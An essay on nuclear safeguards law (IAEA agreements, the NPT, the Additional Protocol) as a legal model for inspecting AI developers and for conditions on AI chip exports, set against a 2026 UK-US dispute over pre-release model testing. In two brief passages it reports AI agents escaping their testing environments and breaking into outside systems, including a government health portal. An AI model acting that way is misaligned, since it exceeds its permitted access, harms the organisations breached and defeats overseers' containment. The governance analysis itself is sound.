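# Nuclear safeguards agreements and the Additional Protocol as a legal template for inspecting AI developers

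## Why a government AI evaluator has no right of entry abroad

Nuclear safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, makes to ensure that states do not use civilian nuclear material and plants to make weapons. Its inspectors work inside plants in foreign countries, some of them privately owned, and the owners cannot lawfully turn them away when they arrive. The inspectors' right to enter, examine and report rests on a chain of legal instruments that governments have built up since 1957. An inspection mandate is a right of this kind, which does not depend on the inspected party's consent at the time.

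No public body has a mandate to inspect an AI developer, meaning a company or other body that trains advanced AI models, in another country. A handful of public bodies, known as government AI evaluators, test such models. The best funded is the UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023. It tests foreign developers' models because the developers let it, and in the autumn of 2026 they stopped allowing this for a while at the request of their own government.

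### The dispute of September and October 2026

On 1 September 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. The Financial Times first reported that the UK institute did not get access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, and the company gave no reason. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a House of Commons committee chairman that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra, the new flagship model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, before its release.

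A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters, whose report CNA published as *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The senior US official explained that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump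 tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, which adds support beyond Politico's two unnamed sources.

The White House wanted American computer systems secured before anyone abroad, including allies, handled models that can find security flaws in them. That concern deserves to be taken seriously, because several AI systems had recently broken into outside computers, including an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government health portal in June.

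The request may have caused Anthropic's decision of 1 September, but this is less certain than some reports suggest. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats the request as the cause, while Mint writes only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. The best evidence is Anthropic's launch announcement, in which the company said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reproduces this passage in translation. The US government therefore probably influenced the decision, but the passage doesn't show when the request was made.

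On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. Rozen, writing for Reuters the same day, got no immediate response from spokespeople for President Trump or either company. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, informed Parliament on 12 October in a statement titled *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). It described weeks of work with the developers and the US government "to retain access" and confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It did not include terms, a duration or any American undertaking. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, in an interview carried by NDTV Profit, Narayan replied that a country reliant on another's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest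 generation of models, but did not say the same about the next generation.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. If the same policy was the reason Mythos 5.1 was withheld, the interruption lasted at least 40 days.

### Access by voluntary agreement

The UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it relies on goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. De Zoete describes the basis of his work as "long-standing arrangements".

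Its American counterpart began in a similar position. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that promised it access to major models before and after their public release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that these documents are not legally binding. The AI Security Institute also lists an April 2024 agreement between the two governments, under which the British and American institutes would test models jointly and share access to them. Washington still made its request two years later.

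An arrangement like this can end if the evaluator walks away, the developer declines to submit a model, or the developer's government intervenes. The US government had already intervened in June 2026, when it imposed temporary export restrictions that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the restrictions after weeks of negotiation. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a later CNBC report that developers' lists of trusted partners would need government approval. It also cites a White House official who told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The two claims can be reconciled. A White House request isn't legally binding, but in September the companies had to choose between disappointing a British testing body and displeasing their own government,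 and it was easy to predict that they would side with their government.

The voluntary approach has advantages. It needs no treaty or statute, so it could begin within months, and pre-release testing has found dozens of vulnerabilities. A developer may also show a trusted partner things it would keep from an inspector with a warrant. Even the US government's scheme for testing models for dangerous cyber abilities, finalised in the summer of 2026, is voluntary, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026).

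The weakness is that an evaluator can fail to get access to the models it most wants to see, without the public knowing. When asked in January 2026 which developers had given the institute early access to their newest models, Narayan (2026) answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested, so the public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper.

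British policy has since stayed within this model. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails", one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. In the same announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, but a company may decline both the request and the offer.

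### Official powers on another state's territory

In his speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) hinted at legislation. He recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Factory Act of that year let the inspectors enter any mill while it was working, but those mills were in Britain. An Act of Parliament would not give inspectors the same right to enter the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco.

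A government AI evaluator has no right of entry abroad because a basic rule of international law bars a state from exercising its official powers on another state's territory without that state's consent. The classic statement of this rule is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled on a collision at sea between a French and a Turkish ship. The court gave states considerable room to apply their laws to events outside their borders, but said that a state may not act with public authority inside another state unless custom or a treaty permits it.

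Parliament could make rules for foreign AI developers but could enforce them only in Britain. It could make testing by the institute a condition of selling a model in Britain, and could fine a company that refused or bar it from the market. The EU's AI Act already reaches foreign developers through the European market, and some US states regulate developers too. But Parliament could not send an official to California with power to open a server room, copy records or question staff. An American export restriction could also interfere with the market condition by forbidding the company to hand over a model that British law required it to provide.

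A company's invitation does not give a foreign evaluator a right of entry. A US developer can show a British official around its offices, but the official has no powers there, must leave when asked, and has no claim against the United States if the invitation lapses.

Nuclear inspectors are subject to the same rule. Rockwood (2013), in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, the IAEA's own introduction to the subject, stresses that the safeguards provisions in the agency's founding statute are "not self-executing". A state must consent to inspection, usually by concluding a safeguards agreement, and joining the agency does not by itself count as consent.

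Nuclear inspection and AI evaluation both rest on consent, but they differ in when consent is given and in the consequences of refusing. A state that has signed a safeguards agreement has consented in advance to a whole class of inspections for as long as the agreement lasts. If it later refuses entry to an inspector who is entitled to enter, it breaks a legal obligation, and the inspector's superiors have a body to report it to. Consent given visit by visit, or model by model, creates no such obligation. Nobody has pointed to any legal duty that Anthropic broke by withholding Mythos 5.1, or that Washington broke by asking.

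Consent given by treaty has limits, since the IAEA must consult a state about which inspectors it sends there, and a state can leave a treaty. But leaving is public and requires notice, while an AI developer can decline to share a model with a foreign evaluator without announcing it or giving notice.

### The agency, the treaty and the layers of law

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to the United Nations for an organisation that would spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and verify that nobody misused them. Its Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957. The Statute authorises safeguards on material, equipment and plants that the agency helps to supply, on any arrangement between states whose parties ask for them, and on a state's own nuclear activities if that state asks. Where safeguards apply, inspectors have broad powers on paper, with access "at all times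 to all places and data" and to the people who work with safeguarded items, as far as their checks require.

The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, takes the agency's main decisions on safeguards. It approved the first safeguards procedures in 1961 and each of the model texts since. It can also call on a state to remedy a breach and can report the matter to the UN Security Council. An inspector's finding therefore goes to a committee of governments.

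Most of the consent to inspection comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 5 March 1970. Rockwood calls it the first and only global treaty that requires IAEA safeguards. Each state without nuclear weapons that joins it commits not to make or acquire them, and to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". This commitment applies regardless of who owns the plant, so a private company's fuel factory is subject to inspection even though the company itself has signed no agreement with the IAEA.

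The Non-Proliferation Treaty treats its members unequally. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise not to pass such weapons on or help others get them. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards, though all five have accepted some voluntarily. This is an awkward precedent for AI because the United States and China, whose developers an AI inspectorate would most need to inspect, are both exempt.

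A treaty promise alone doesn't get an inspector into a factory. The states that built the nuclear system added further instruments over four decades, each to address a question the others left open.

| Layer | Nuclear instrument | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | NPT, Article III | Has the state promised to accept inspection, and of which activities? |
| Agency agreement | Comprehensive safeguards agreement between the state and the IAEA | What must the state report, and what may the agency check? |
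| Facility terms | Subsidiary arrangements, with an attachment for each plant | Where in this plant do inspectors go, and what do they measure there? |
| Protocol | Additional Protocol, on a model text of 1997 | What if the activity is somewhere the state has not declared? |
| National law | Statutes and licence conditions | Must the plant's owner open the door? |
| Breach procedure | IAEA Statute, Article XII.C | Who decides that the state has broken its agreement, and what follows? |

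The Additional Protocol is optional, and a state can conclude it only in addition to a safeguards agreement. A British evaluator seeking to inspect an American developer's premises has no equivalent to anything listed in the table.

### Testing a model and inspecting a site

In the 2026 dispute, "access" meant access to models, which is much less than nuclear inspectors have. The UK's AI Security Institute gives a model tasks and measures how well it does them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes evaluations by area of risk, including cyber capabilities, and assesses the safeguards that developers build in. The institute can do this kind of work from London over a network connection, as long as the developer keeps the connection open.

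The evaluator learns only about the model it was given. It cannot learn about models the developer trained and kept to itself, how much computing power went into a training run, or who inside the company can copy the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and all a thief would need to steal it. Finding out requires access to records, machines and staff, and mostly somebody on the premises. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped their testing environments and breached other organisations. To verify the company's account, an outside body would have to read the logs and talk to the engineers, because questioning the finished model would reveal little.

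Remote testing and site inspection also face different legal obstacles. Remote testing puts no foreign official on American soil, so if the developer is willing, the territorial rule on official powers barely applies. But the developer's government can still block foreign access to the model, as Washington did in June. Site inspection falls directly under the territorial rule, so it needs the host state's consent before it can start.

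A treaty that secured only remote testing could therefore be fairly limited. The home state would promise not to obstruct its developers when they share models with a named evaluator, perhaps after a review of fixed length, which would address the US concern about securing its own systems first. That promise would have covered the September 2026 dispute, provided the developers still wanted to cooperate. Compelling developers to cooperate, or searching for models that nobody had submitted, would require the home state to bind its companies by law and admit foreign officials.

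## 1957–1968: inspection rights attached to exported items, and what they suggest for AI chips

The first states to admit foreign nuclear inspectors did so as a condition of buying reactors and fuel, which few countries could make in the 1950s. The United States, the leading supplier, sold to buyers who promised peaceful use and let American officials check. In the 1960s it began handing these checks to the IAEA. These conditions of sale are the closest nuclear precedent for American controls on exports of advanced AI chips, the processors that developers link by the thousand to train models.

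### What the Statute allowed

The drafters of the IAEA's Statute expected the agency to supply nuclear material itself. Under Articles IX to XI, members would make it available to the agency, which would pass it on to states with approved projects. Those states had to accept safeguards and promise not to use the help for any military purpose.

Article XII.A sets out what the agency may do in return. The agency may examine a plant's design, require operating records and approve how the state extracts plutonium from used fuel. It may also require the state to deposit surplus plutonium with it, to prevent stockpiling. The state may send officials with the inspectors, provided the officials don't delay them. If a state breaks its promises and fails to put things right, the agency may take back the supplied goods. These powers apply only "to the extent relevant to the project or arrangement",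 so an inspector sent to check one reactor has no right to inspect a neighbouring one on that basis.

Most nuclear trade went directly from one government to another. It came under safeguards when states asked the agency to apply them under Article III.A.5. Rockwood notes that when a single state made the request, it was usually a buyer whose supplier had insisted on safeguards.

The agency wrote its procedures gradually. The Board approved ad hoc arrangements in 1959 and, in 1961, a first general document that covered only small reactors. It added large reactors in 1964 and rewrote the whole system in 1965. It then added rules for reprocessing plants in 1966 and for plants that convert and fabricate fuel in 1968. Until 1966, therefore, the agency had no standard procedure for reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel and so first make it available in a form that a bomb-maker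 could use.

The finished text is the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968), usually called INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 after its document number. Its procedures become binding only when a state and the agency write them into an agreement. The resulting agreement is item-specific, meaning it covers only listed material, equipment and plants, and whatever those items produce.

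### How a supplier passed its rights to the agency

Japan, the United States and the IAEA signed an early three-party agreement in September 1963 (*Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan*, 1963, "The World and Japan" Database). A 1958 bilateral agreement already gave the United States the right to check how Japan used American nuclear goods, and the two governments now asked the agency to do the checking.

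When a shipment arrived, the United States and Japan jointly notified the IAEA, normally within two weeks. The agency put the goods on an inventory unless it replied within thirty days that it could not safeguard them. While an item was on the inventory, the United States suspended its own inspection rights over it, so Japan did not have to admit two sets of inspectors to the same reactor. Those rights would revive if the item came off the inventory.

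The United States also agreed not to make military use of any plutonium that Japan produced with American equipment and sent back. American negotiators secured an option that made this promise easier to keep. The United States could put an equal amount of other material under safeguards and admit inspectors only to the place where it kept that material.

If Japan misused an item, the agreement allowed the Board to ask the United States to demand its goods back. A party could take a dispute to arbitration, but the Board could order that its findings of non-compliance take effect in the meantime.

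The United States made the same arrangement with other buyers. At a hearing in the mid-1960s, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy noted that the United States and six other nations had amended their agreements the previous year to allow such transfers. Britain made a similar agreement with Japan in 1967. According to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (1967), it covered goods Britain had already delivered as well as later shipments.

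### How safeguards spread from one item to another

Under INFCIRC/66, material comes under safeguards when a supplier or the state submits it, or when it is used with something already under safeguards. If a state puts uranium from its own mines into an imported reactor, the agency safeguards that uranium and the plutonium that forms in it. If the state puts imported fuel into a reactor it built itself, the agency safeguards the resulting plutonium and may inspect the reactor while the fuel is there. If the state then makes new fuel from that plutonium, the plutonium produced from the new fuel also comes under safeguards. The IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) confirms that this continues through later generations.

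The drafters set a rule for home-built reactors that burn a mixture of safeguarded and other fuel. If safeguarded material supplies at least 30 per cent of the fissionable atoms in the reactor, all the new plutonium comes under safeguards. Below that threshold, safeguards apply to a proportional share, so if 20 per cent of the fissionable atoms come from safeguarded material, one fifth of the new plutonium is safeguarded.

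The more nuclear material a reactor contains or can produce, the more often inspectors may visit, from no routine visits for the smallest amounts to access at all times for the largest.

A state may ask the agency to exempt small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards. The allowance is one kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent in enriched uranium. Below 20 per cent enrichment, each kilogram of uranium counts towards the allowance as five times the square of its enrichment, in kilograms. At 3 per cent, typical of power-reactor fuel, this comes to 5 × 0.03², or 0.0045 kilograms, so the allowance covers about 222 kilograms. Separate exemptions cover reactors under three megawatts and larger amounts of natural uranium.

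The state may also swap a safeguarded batch for another of the same element. The replacement must not already be under safeguards and must contain at least as much fissionable material at a similar or higher concentration. The concentration rule stops a state from replacing highly enriched uranium with a larger quantity of less enriched uranium containing the same amount of fissionable material.

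Safeguards on material end when the state returns it to the original supplier, though plutonium produced in it stays under safeguards if the state has separated it. They also end when the agency decides that the material has been consumed or is practically irrecoverable. Before a state exports safeguarded material, the agency must satisfy itself that acceptable safeguards will apply at the destination, unless the material is going back to its supplier or leaving temporarily for processing.

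Under the original rules, safeguards could also end because the agreement expired. The 1963 agreement with Japan ran for only four years, after which the parties had to extend it. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so a buyer could in principle have waited for the agreement to expire. In 1973 the Board fixed this for new agreements by tying their duration to the actual use of the supplied items. It also decided that the duties would continue for supplied material and its products until the agency ended safeguards on them.

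### India's test of 1974

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States had provided the heavy water, a form of water that lets a reactor run on natural uranium. India had promised both suppliers that its use would be peaceful, but the IAEA did not safeguard the reactor. Foreign Policy (1986) described India as the only country to have exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes.

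The suppliers had anticipated trouble before India's 1974 test. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Canadian officials learned in 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear device. India insisted that it was free to use the technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives. Schneider (1974) wrote in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable sent on the day of the test, that the United States had told India in a 1970 note that it did not consider nuclear explosions peaceful research. But the 1956 promise had not defined "peaceful", and India used that word for its device.

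Agency safeguards would have helped with only part of this. Inspectors would have kept accounts of the plutonium from CIRUS, so India could hardly have removed enough for a bomb without their noticing. But India could still have argued that its explosion was "peaceful", because the standard promise at the time ruled out "any military purpose" without mentioning explosives. In February 1975, nine months after the test, the IAEA's Director General told the Board that the promise covered nuclear explosive devices of any kind. Many later agreements state this explicitly.

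Canada cut off nuclear cooperation after the test, but CIRUS ran until 2010. A supplier can demand that a reactor be returned but has no practical way to recover it. Its leverage is greatest before delivery, and afterwards depends on whether the buyer needs more fuel, spare parts or heavy water.

India could also have built a second reactor without foreign help, and no item-specific agreement would have covered it. In Israel in 1989, according to the IAEA study of the Middle East, inspectors could visit the 5-megawatt research reactor at Soreq but had no right to enter the 26-megawatt reactor in the Negev desert. India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, still have item-specific agreements. The IAEA treats states with such agreements as a separate category, as in *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (2016).

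### American conditions on AI chips

Since October 2022, American exporters have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and the department later extended the requirement to many other countries. The department can attach conditions to a licence, and its officers visit foreign buyers to check whether the goods are where they should be. These visits, called end-use checks, need the host government's consent under the territorial rule described earlier.

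Under a policy announced in October 2022, the United States can penalize companies whose governments block checks on exported items. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, the Commerce Department can put the company on a warning list. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology. This pressure works on companies that want to keep buying American technology.

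The terms depend on the buyer. In November 2025 the department approved sales to G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if it met security and reporting requirements. For China, a January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than Blackwell. The exporter must have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips before shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen its customers, including those who use the chips remotely. Washington changed its terms for China several times in 2025, so a buyer cannot rely on them as Japan could rely on its 1963 agreement.

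The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, also sought to require exporters to verify where their chips are. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers the best-developed method to be one in which a trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within five milliseconds means that the chip is no more than about 750 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because network congestion also causes delay. Belfield expects diversion to add a few microseconds to the reply time, but moving a chip to another continent would add tens of milliseconds, which is much easier to measure.

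Several governments have begun to coordinate. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen technology supply chains. Its first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology (VOA, 2026). The partners include Britain, India and two large Gulf buyers, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. VOA's list of signatories does not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, which Belfield counts among the key suppliers, and VOA reports no inspection terms. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings.

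Under the arrangements for end-use checks and licences, the supplier's government or a company under its orders does the checking. American nuclear trade with Japan was at roughly this stage in 1958.

### A chip agreement on the model of 1968

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which participating states would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safeguards. He borrows the idea from the export clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The older item-specific model offers a smaller first step because it would need only one supplier, one buyer and an inspecting body. The table adapts the main rules of INFCIRC/66 to chips.

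| Subject | Nuclear rule | Possible chip clause |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | Supplier and buyer jointly notify the IAEA of each shipment | Supplier and buyer notify the inspecting body of each chip's serial number and location |
| Exemption | One kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent | Holdings too small for a large training run |
| Substitution | Same element, equal content, similar or higher concentration | Equal computing speed, with equally fast connections between chips |
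| Resale | No transfer until the IAEA is satisfied about the destination | No new owner or country until the inspecting body accepts the new holder |
| Scrapping | Safeguards end when material is irrecoverable | Duties on a chip end when an inspector confirms its destruction |
| Duration | Until the IAEA ends safeguards on the item | Until the inspecting body removes the chip from its list |

Much of this is workable. Belfield estimates that reports from only six companies would be enough for a basic registry: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He would hold the last registered owner responsible for a missing chip, which gives each owner a reason to check the next owner. Random audits would probably catch serious diversion, because a large training run needs many chips in one place. The scrapping clause matters because, without a witness to the destruction,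 an owner could report a thousand chips as broken and sell them abroad.

A harder question is whether duties should follow the models that a buyer trains on the chips. Under the nuclear precedent they would, since a model is a product of listed equipment much as plutonium is a product of a supplied reactor. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a similar rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, including some that foreign companies would train abroad on American chips. It abandoned the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying.

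Plutonium sent abroad is missing from where it was, and making more takes a reactor. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes and send the copies abroad, and an inspector would find nothing missing. A company that returned its chips could keep the models, and a promise to delete the models would be nearly impossible to verify. The 30 per cent rule fails as well. If listed chips did a fifth of the computing for a model, nobody could put a fifth of the model under safeguards, so an agreement would need a single threshold above which the whole model counted.

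Drafters would also have to decide whether the duties cover later models derived from the first. Developers often train a new model on the output of an older one, which resembles turning safeguarded plutonium into fuel for the next reactor. If every such descendant counted, the list would soon include thousands of small models that inspectors have no interest in. A reasonable compromise would require the holder of listed chips to report any training run above a set size and let inspectors examine the resulting model at that site. The duty would apply to the run and the first copy of the model, and no one would have to track every later copy.

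The handover of inspection rights could closely follow the 1963 agreement. If the United Arab Emirates were the buyer, it and the United States would jointly register each delivery of chips with an international body, and the United States would suspend its own checks on those chips while they stayed on the register. The Emirates would gain inspectors who do not answer to a single foreign government, and longer notice of any change in terms. The United States would keep its rights in reserve in case the body failed. It might also have to accept inspection of models that an American company trained in the Gulf and brought home, as it accepted obligations on plutonium returned from Japan.

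No international inspectorate for AI chips exists yet, and the United States has less reason to hand over its checks than it did in 1963, when it was using its own agreements to build an international safeguards system. It now uses chip licences partly to hold back a rival, and an impartial inspectorate might certify a buyer that it would prefer to refuse.

### Domestic chips and rented computing

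The main objection to this model is that a buyer can avoid the conditions by not importing the items. China, the country most targeted by American export controls, is developing its own AI chips, and these carry no foreign conditions, just as a home-built reactor in India carried none. Export limits also give a government more reason to pay for domestic production. A developer can avoid importing chips altogether by renting computing power in another country.

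Careful drafting can solve part of the rental problem. INFCIRC/66 covers material that a state processes or uses in a listed plant, whoever owns the material. A chip agreement could likewise cover any large training run on listed chips, whoever rents them, and require the data centre's owner to report it. This would cover a foreign developer renting from a listed data centre in Abu Dhabi, but not one renting in Virginia, because the United States, as the supplier, would have listed no chips at home.

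Belfield responds to the argument about domestic chips by saying that suppliers have leverage while supply is concentrated. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Buyers also cannot rely on a stockpile for long, since each new generation of chips soon makes the last uncompetitive. Chip suppliers therefore have leverage that Canada lacked over CIRUS. Belfield also describes chips that would stop working, or slow down, without a regularly renewed digital certificate, which would let a supplier act even after delivery, though buyers would have good reason to distrust such chips.

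The reply is sound for the Gulf states but weaker for China. In September 2024 Belfield judged that Chinese self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away" and that smuggling was relatively small. Both judgements will eventually stop being true, and strict conditions on sales will make that happen sooner. Suppliers therefore have limited time to trade access to chips for commitments that outlast their market position, such as a buyer's agreement to inspection of all its large data centres, including any it later fills with its own chips.

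Even at its strongest, this leverage would not get a British evaluator into OpenAI or Anthropic, because conditions of sale bind buyers and the United States is the main seller. Only the other states in the supply chain could use the method on American developers. The Netherlands, for instance, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Either could in theory demand inspections in return for supply, but both depend on American protection, so neither is likely to try.

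## 1968–1971: the NPT promise and the separate agreement with the agency

Safeguards imposed as a condition of sale cover only what the supplier sells. The NPT, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, placed the duty to accept safeguards on the state itself, so it also covered reactors the state built on its own. But inspectors gain a right of entry only when the state concludes its own agreement with the IAEA.

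### The four paragraphs of Article III

The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967 but left Article III, the inspection clause, blank. They had not agreed on who would inspect West Germany and its neighbours, and they added the text only in January 1968.

In paragraph 1, a state promises to accept safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material, "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded" with the IAEA (quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*). Inspectors therefore have no right of entry until that agreement is in place. When a state joins the treaty, it owes the other parties an agreement but owes the IAEA nothing yet, because the agency is not a party. Paragraph 1 also allows inspectors to check only whether the state is keeping its promise not to make nuclear weapons, which excludes matters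 such as a plant's safety or tax compliance.

Paragraph 2 of Article III commits every party, including nuclear-weapon states, not to provide nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material involved is under the safeguards the article requires. For two decades, several exporters took this to require safeguards only on the goods they sold and whatever those goods produced, which let them keep selling to countries outside the treaty under item-specific agreements. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material a condition of new sales. It exempted India from this condition in 2008.

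The ban gives a state with nuclear ambitions a practical reason to conclude its agreement. Nuclear Engineering International's *Russia Equatorial Guinea nuclear pact* reports that Equatorial Guinea, which has no such agreement, has signed a memorandum on nuclear cooperation with Russia. Russia may train specialists there and send advisers, but it may not deliver reactor fuel until safeguards cover it.

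Paragraph 3 requires that safeguards not hold back a party's economic or technological development, or trade in nuclear goods for peaceful purposes. West Germany and Japan had feared that foreign inspectors would slow their plants and steal trade secrets while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states were exempt.

Paragraph 4 required the treaty's first members to begin negotiating with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, by 1 September 1970. A state that joins later must begin by the day it joins. In both cases the agreement must take effect within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. Article III sets no penalty for missing these deadlines.

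### One model for every state

In early 1970 the IAEA had no suitable text because its existing procedures covered only listed items. The Board of Governors set up a committee open to all the agency's members, which worked from June 1970 to March 1971. In April 1971 the Board approved the committee's text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. An agreement based on this model is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

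INFCIRC/153 is a set of drafting instructions, and nearly every paragraph opens with "The Agreement should provide". Part I (26 paragraphs) contains the principles and Part II the procedures. Each state negotiates its own agreement from this template, and the Board approves it. The agreement takes effect when the state notifies the IAEA that it has met its own legal requirements, which often include a vote in parliament. From that date the agency has enforceable rights against the state.

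In paragraph 1 of INFCIRC/153, the state repeats its Article III promise, this time to the IAEA. Paragraph 2 adds the agency's "right and obligation to ensure that safeguards will be applied" to all the material that the promise covers. The right lets the agency insist on inspecting. The obligation matters to everyone else because, with only a right, the agency could quietly spare a powerful member or a generous donor without failing in its own duty.

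The committee debated the word "all" and rejected one government's proposal to limit inspections to material the state had reported. The IAEA still checked little beyond declared material at declared plants for the next twenty years, until the discoveries in Iraq in 1991. It could then change course without a new treaty because its agreements already contained the broader wording.

The rest of Part I reads like a contract between parties who expect to disagree. The agency must avoid interfering unduly with how plants are run and must protect the commercial secrets it learns. A state may object to a particular inspector, though the Board can take up repeated refusals. Each side normally pays its own costs. If negotiation fails to settle a dispute over the agreement's meaning, either side can take it to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. However, a Board finding that it cannot rule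 out diversion is not open to arbitration.

If a state already has an agreement covering listed items when a comprehensive agreement begins, paragraph 24 lets it have the older safeguards suspended while the new agreement is in force. Under paragraph 26, the comprehensive agreement lasts only while the state remains in the NPT, so the older safeguards can resume if the state leaves.

### Euratom's route

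Paragraph 4 of Article III allows states to conclude an agreement with the IAEA jointly. The negotiators had in mind the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which already had its own inspectors in its members' civil plants. Members without nuclear weapons did not want to dismantle that system or receive two sets of inspectors. The Soviet Union objected that America's allies would in effect be inspecting one another.

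The compromise kept both inspectorates. In April 1973 Euratom, seven of its member states and the IAEA signed a single agreement. Euratom keeps the accounts of nuclear material and inspects the plants, while the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings, partly by taking its own measurements. This follows a general rule in INFCIRC/153 that the agency must make full use of a state's own accounting system and not duplicate it needlessly.

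The five founding members of Euratom without nuclear weapons ratified the NPT only in May 1975, once they knew what inspection would involve, and their agreement with the agency took effect in February 1977. Japan, which had no regional partner, held out for terms as favourable as Euratom's, and its agreement took effect in December 1977.

States have since moved between the two routes. IAEA records show that Austria brought its own agreement into force in July 1972. It moved to the Euratom agreement after joining the European Union in 1995. Argentina and Brazil built a joint inspectorate in the 1990s, and their four-party agreement with it and the IAEA has been in force since March 1994.

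### Benefits and delays

Putting the technical detail in separate safeguards agreements, not in the treaty, made it easier for governments to change. Amending the NPT requires the consent of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA Board, and the treaty has never been amended. Amending a safeguards agreement requires only the consent of the state and the agency, and the state can choose a simplified procedure for Part II. A common model also saves the agency from negotiating nearly two hundred separate agreements from scratch, and it assures each state that its competitors have accepted much the same inspections.

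The separate agreement also strengthens the agency's legal position when relations with a state deteriorate. In the summer of 2025 Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. According to the IAEA (2025), Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that a national law could not create obligations for the agency and that Iran's agreement remained the "sole legally binding treaty" on safeguards there. This meant that Iran could not lawfully change the terms by itself, though it did not get inspectors back into every plant.

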